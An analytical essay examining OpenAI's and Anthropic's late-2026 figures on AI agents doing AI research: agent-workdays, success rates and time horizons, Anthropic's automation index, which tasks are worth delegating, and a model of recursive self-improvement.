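On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on human direction, so an agent that completes one such task in six, with a researcher correcting it along the way, could qualify. OpenAI's next goal is an automated researcher by March 2028, also under human supervision.

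By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. OpenAI counts everyone in the organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

The number measures how long agents run, so it isn't equivalent to three additional researchers for every existing one, although *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) notes that it may sound that way. An agent that spends eight hours pursuing a bad idea adds a full agent-workday, while one that takes an hour to finish a job that would take a person eight adds only an eighth of one. A faster model could therefore do more research and still lower the figure. If a researcher runs four agents on the same problem and keeps the best result,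 the running time of all four counts.

By 18 November, when OpenAI published an update, each researcher was using 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The earlier figure of 3.1 is per day of human work, so the two are not directly comparable. If researchers work five days a week, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per working day, which means use grew by a factor of about 2.6 in two months.

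Spending grew even faster. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher's agents cost about $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for work on the NanoGPT speedrun, $2,400 would pay for 16 hours of human labour. For the heaviest tenth of users, agents cost at least $23,000 a day per person. Spending is also an input. OpenAI presumably pays less than its customers for the same computing.

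### What the agents work on

OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of AI research defined by Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. Agents produced more of every kind of output in August than in January. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, research and infrastructure code was still by far the largest use, but technical help and monitoring training runs also grew noticeably. High-level planning made up a minimal share.

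These shares are based on token counts, which understate the importance of planning. A decision to drop a project can fit in one sentence, while a program to load data takes thousands of tokens. An agent could greatly influence a researcher's plans while producing little text.

OpenAI's interviews with its staff suggest that this has started to happen. Pre-training researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training a model, credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on the day of the November update, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people. These are all examples of assistance,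 though they involve the most valuable part of the work.

The clearest sign of delegation at OpenAI is that researchers ask their colleagues for less help. Posts have declined in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions have moved. Several teams saw attendance fall at their troubleshooting office hours, and one stopped holding them. Rising token counts are weaker evidence of delegation because they can also come from people trying more things.

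The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. OpenAI's computing power had grown too, so agents may not have caused the increase.

### Sessions without a clear outcome

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. From January to July, success rates generally rose across several task lengths. The rates exclude sessions whose outcome the classifier marked as uncertain, and this could have raised or lowered them.

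Suppose that out of 100 sessions, 40 succeed, 30 fail and 30 have no clear outcome. The chart would show a success rate of 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. If the unclear sessions were mostly exploratory work without a definite answer, the true rate is probably lower than 57%, because agents do worse where success is hard to define. If researchers often took a good result and closed the session without comment, the true rate is higher.

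Excluding uncertain sessions can also distort the trend. If 40 sessions in 100 succeed in both January and July, but the number of uncertain ones grows from 10 to 40, the charted success rate rises from 44% to 67% even though the agents haven't improved. OpenAI also drops any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, which probably removes some of the longest and most unusual tasks.

Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention, so these successes are weak evidence of what agents can do alone. An intervention could be a one-line reminder or an hour of debugging, and both count the same. If an agent finishes a six-hour task with only a one-sentence intervention, the researcher gains almost as much as she would from full delegation.

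### Naam's flat horizon

OpenAI's November update instead reports how often agents succeed without help. From March to October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Naam gives a much less favourable reading of OpenAI's data on real research tasks. He argues that the agents' 80% horizon has stayed near 15 minutes. Both descriptions can be correct. If the typical task in each range takes three and six hours, the logistic rule for time horizons gives these estimates:

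| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold from March to October, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Success declined much more slowly with task length in October than in March (b fell from 1.0 to 0.66). The agents had learned to finish some long tasks but had not become reliable on short ones.

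The 80% estimate is fragile because it extrapolates from tasks of several hours to tasks of minutes. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the estimate would be 25 minutes. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise may not come entirely from better agents.

Which horizon matters to a researcher deciding whether to delegate depends on how much harm a failure would do. If a test quickly shows whether the agent's code works, a 50% success rate is useful and the 50% horizon is the relevant one. If an unnoticed error could ruin a week of training, the 80% horizon is more relevant, though even an 80% success rate may be too low.

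The estimate of 2 hours 21 minutes is also far below the horizon of at least 16 hours that METR measured for an early Mythos Preview in the spring. The models differ, and OpenAI's researchers may keep the easiest work for other tools. But a gap of almost sevenfold is hard to explain unless real research is harder for agents than benchmark tasks of the same length.

### Anthropic's automation index

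Anthropic measures delegation more directly, by rating how much of each kind of research work Claude does. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. It "leads" at AL4, completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

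Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D in February 2026 and 26% in August. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, so at least 64% was at the "collaborates" level, which is close to assistance. None of the work reached AL5, the level at which an AI finds a problem, works out what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys a solution by itself.

"Leads" is also somewhat weaker than delegation. Someone who supervises an agent by watching it throughout a task and occasionally redirecting it may not save much time.

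Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. A researcher who spends two hours repairing Claude's code may write on Slack only that the task is finished, and a model reading the message could conclude that Claude led it. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A constant bias in the ratings would not produce a rise from under 1% to 26%, so much of the increase is probably real.

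Part of the increase could come from new work, though. Suppose Claude leads one of 100 equally large tasks in February. If it gets good enough at certain small jobs that researchers add 34 new ones for it to lead, it leads 35 of 134 tasks in August, or 26%, even though researchers still do all their old work the same way. An index based on a fixed list of February's tasks would avoid this problem but miss valuable work that AI has made possible.

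If the 26% were a share of the hours that research would take without AI, the speedup could be roughly calculated as follows. Of every 100 hours, Claude would lead 26 and collaborate in 64, and people would do the other 10 alone. If instructing Claude and checking its work take a quarter of the original time, the 26 hours shrink to 6.5, which saves 19.5. If assistance makes the 64 hours go 1.5 times as fast, it saves another 21.3. The 100 hours of work then take about 59, a 1.7x speedup, and slightly more than half of the saving comes from assistance.

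On these assumptions, delegation saves more time than assistance once Claude leads 28% of the work, or 36% if assistance gives a 2x speedup. Anthropic may therefore have been close to the crossover in August, and its index was rising fast. But if researchers had been unable to delegate the 26 hours of work, they would have used assistance on it and saved 8.7 hours, so delegating added only about 11 hours to the saving.

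In an investigation that ended later, on 29 October, METR still found that AI contributed more by assisting researchers than by working autonomously, but it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Sam McCandlish reproduced by ETV Bharat.

### Which research tasks to delegate

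OpenAI's breakdown by kind of work is the best guide to where delegating to agents is already faster than working with AI assistance. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives success rates for broad categories between August and October, and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds rates for some individual tasks. Using GDPval's ratio of checking time to working time, delegation is faster than assistance that speeds people up 1.5x if agents' success rates are above 55% when people redo failures by hand, or above 32% when they redo them with AI.

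| Kind of work | Unaided success rate | Delegate if redoing failures by hand? | Delegate if redoing failures with AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | Yes | Yes |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | Yes | Yes |
| Communication | 69% | Yes | Yes |
| Analysis | 58% | Yes | Yes |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | No | Yes |
| Launching training runs | 35% | No | Yes |
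| Building training and test environments | 29% | No | No |
| Writing code that serves models | 25% | No | No |

The last column is more realistic for researchers who already use agents. Delegation is ahead there for six of the eight kinds of work, but by only three points for launching training runs. Checking an analysis may also mean repeating much of it, in which case a 58% success rate would not be enough to make delegation worthwhile. TechRadar reports that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of work to correct.

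The table can also make handing over monitoring look safer than it is. A researcher can redo code that an agent got wrong, but she can't go back and catch a fault it missed overnight. If the fault wasted 12 hours on thousands of chips, the loss could exceed everything she saved by not monitoring the run herself. OpenAI's figures don't separate missed faults from harmless failures, such as a badly written status report.

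Researchers most firmly claim an advantage over agents in deciding what to work on, which the table doesn't cover. Staff at OpenAI said agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop" that needed close review before anyone built on it. One pre-training researcher agreed that he was better than agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that he would stay better for long.

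thezvi, who writes a newsletter on AI, expects the change to come soon. He says a naive extrapolation from METR's findings at Anthropic puts fully automated AI research less than a year away. Naam's reading of the task data points the other way. The published figures can't settle this, because they show agents improving quickly at finishing some tasks and hardly at all at choosing them.

### What researchers would give up for their agents

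OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Giving up 40% of headcount makes sense if six people with agents get as much done as ten without them, which implies an uplift of 1.67x. Giving up 30% of computing power implies an uplift of only 1.34x under Greenblatt's formula.

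Both figures are far below the 12x that staff at Anthropic reported in October. Someone who produced 12 times as much with AI should be willing to give up 92% of her team to keep it. The companies are different, and people may be reluctant to trade away colleagues, even hypothetically. Staff may have assumed that they could keep older agents, in which case the answers measure only what the newest ones add. Even so, people probably think harder when asked what they would give up than when asked how much faster they feel.

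A smaller poll at OpenAI suggests a higher value for agents. In it, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to having a 2024 model and the help of a mid-career human engineer. This is hard to reconcile with the headcount answer in the larger poll, which puts the value of agents at two thirds of a colleague per researcher. Researchers in the smaller poll compared agents with an engineer who takes instructions, while those in the larger poll compared them with teammates who may contribute their own ideas.

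The models' capabilities have grown more slowly than the use of agents. OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. That is about 17% faster than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, but the periods overlap and the versions of the index may differ.

### Whether the gains feed on themselves

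Handing over more research matters partly because it could make AI progress accelerate by itself, as better agents speed up the research that produces better agents. Cunningham and Whitfill, with seven other economists, model this loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In a note for METR about the paper, they explain that some people call any feedback from AI's abilities to its own development "recursive self-improvement", while others use the term only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or only for progress without human involvement. They avoid it as a technical term and ask instead how strong the feedback is.

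A simplified version shows why its strength matters. Suppose each gain in AI's abilities helps researchers produce a further gain f times as large. The original gain then grows to

1 + f + f² + ... = 1 / (1 − f)

times its size, as long as f is below 1. At f = 0.5, the loop doubles every gain. At 0.9, it multiplies it by ten, so small errors in measuring f matter much more as it approaches 1. At 1 or above, the gains never die out, and progress can sustain its own acceleration.

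The paper finds that feedback is not currently strong enough for that. Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration behind this finding very loose and a first draft, and they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The acceleration could fizzle out if data, experiments or computing power ran short, or if AI's gains stayed confined to particular algorithms or to research itself, but they don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming.

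The biggest uncertainty in their model is how much an increase in AI's abilities speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. Agent runtime and the share of work that Claude leads don't measure this, because they track earlier steps in the loop. An 11-fold rise in runtime is compatible with a large speedup or almost none.

Cunningham and Whitfill say that laboratories have released a lot of useful data over the past six months but could release much more, and their paper lists the data they want. A record of algorithmic gains over time, with the labour and computing power used to achieve them, would do the most to reduce their uncertainty. To compare delegation with assistance, outsiders would also need to know how much human time went into each delegated task, including failed ones, and how many sessions had uncertain outcomes. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis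 of the speed of AI progress inside the company.
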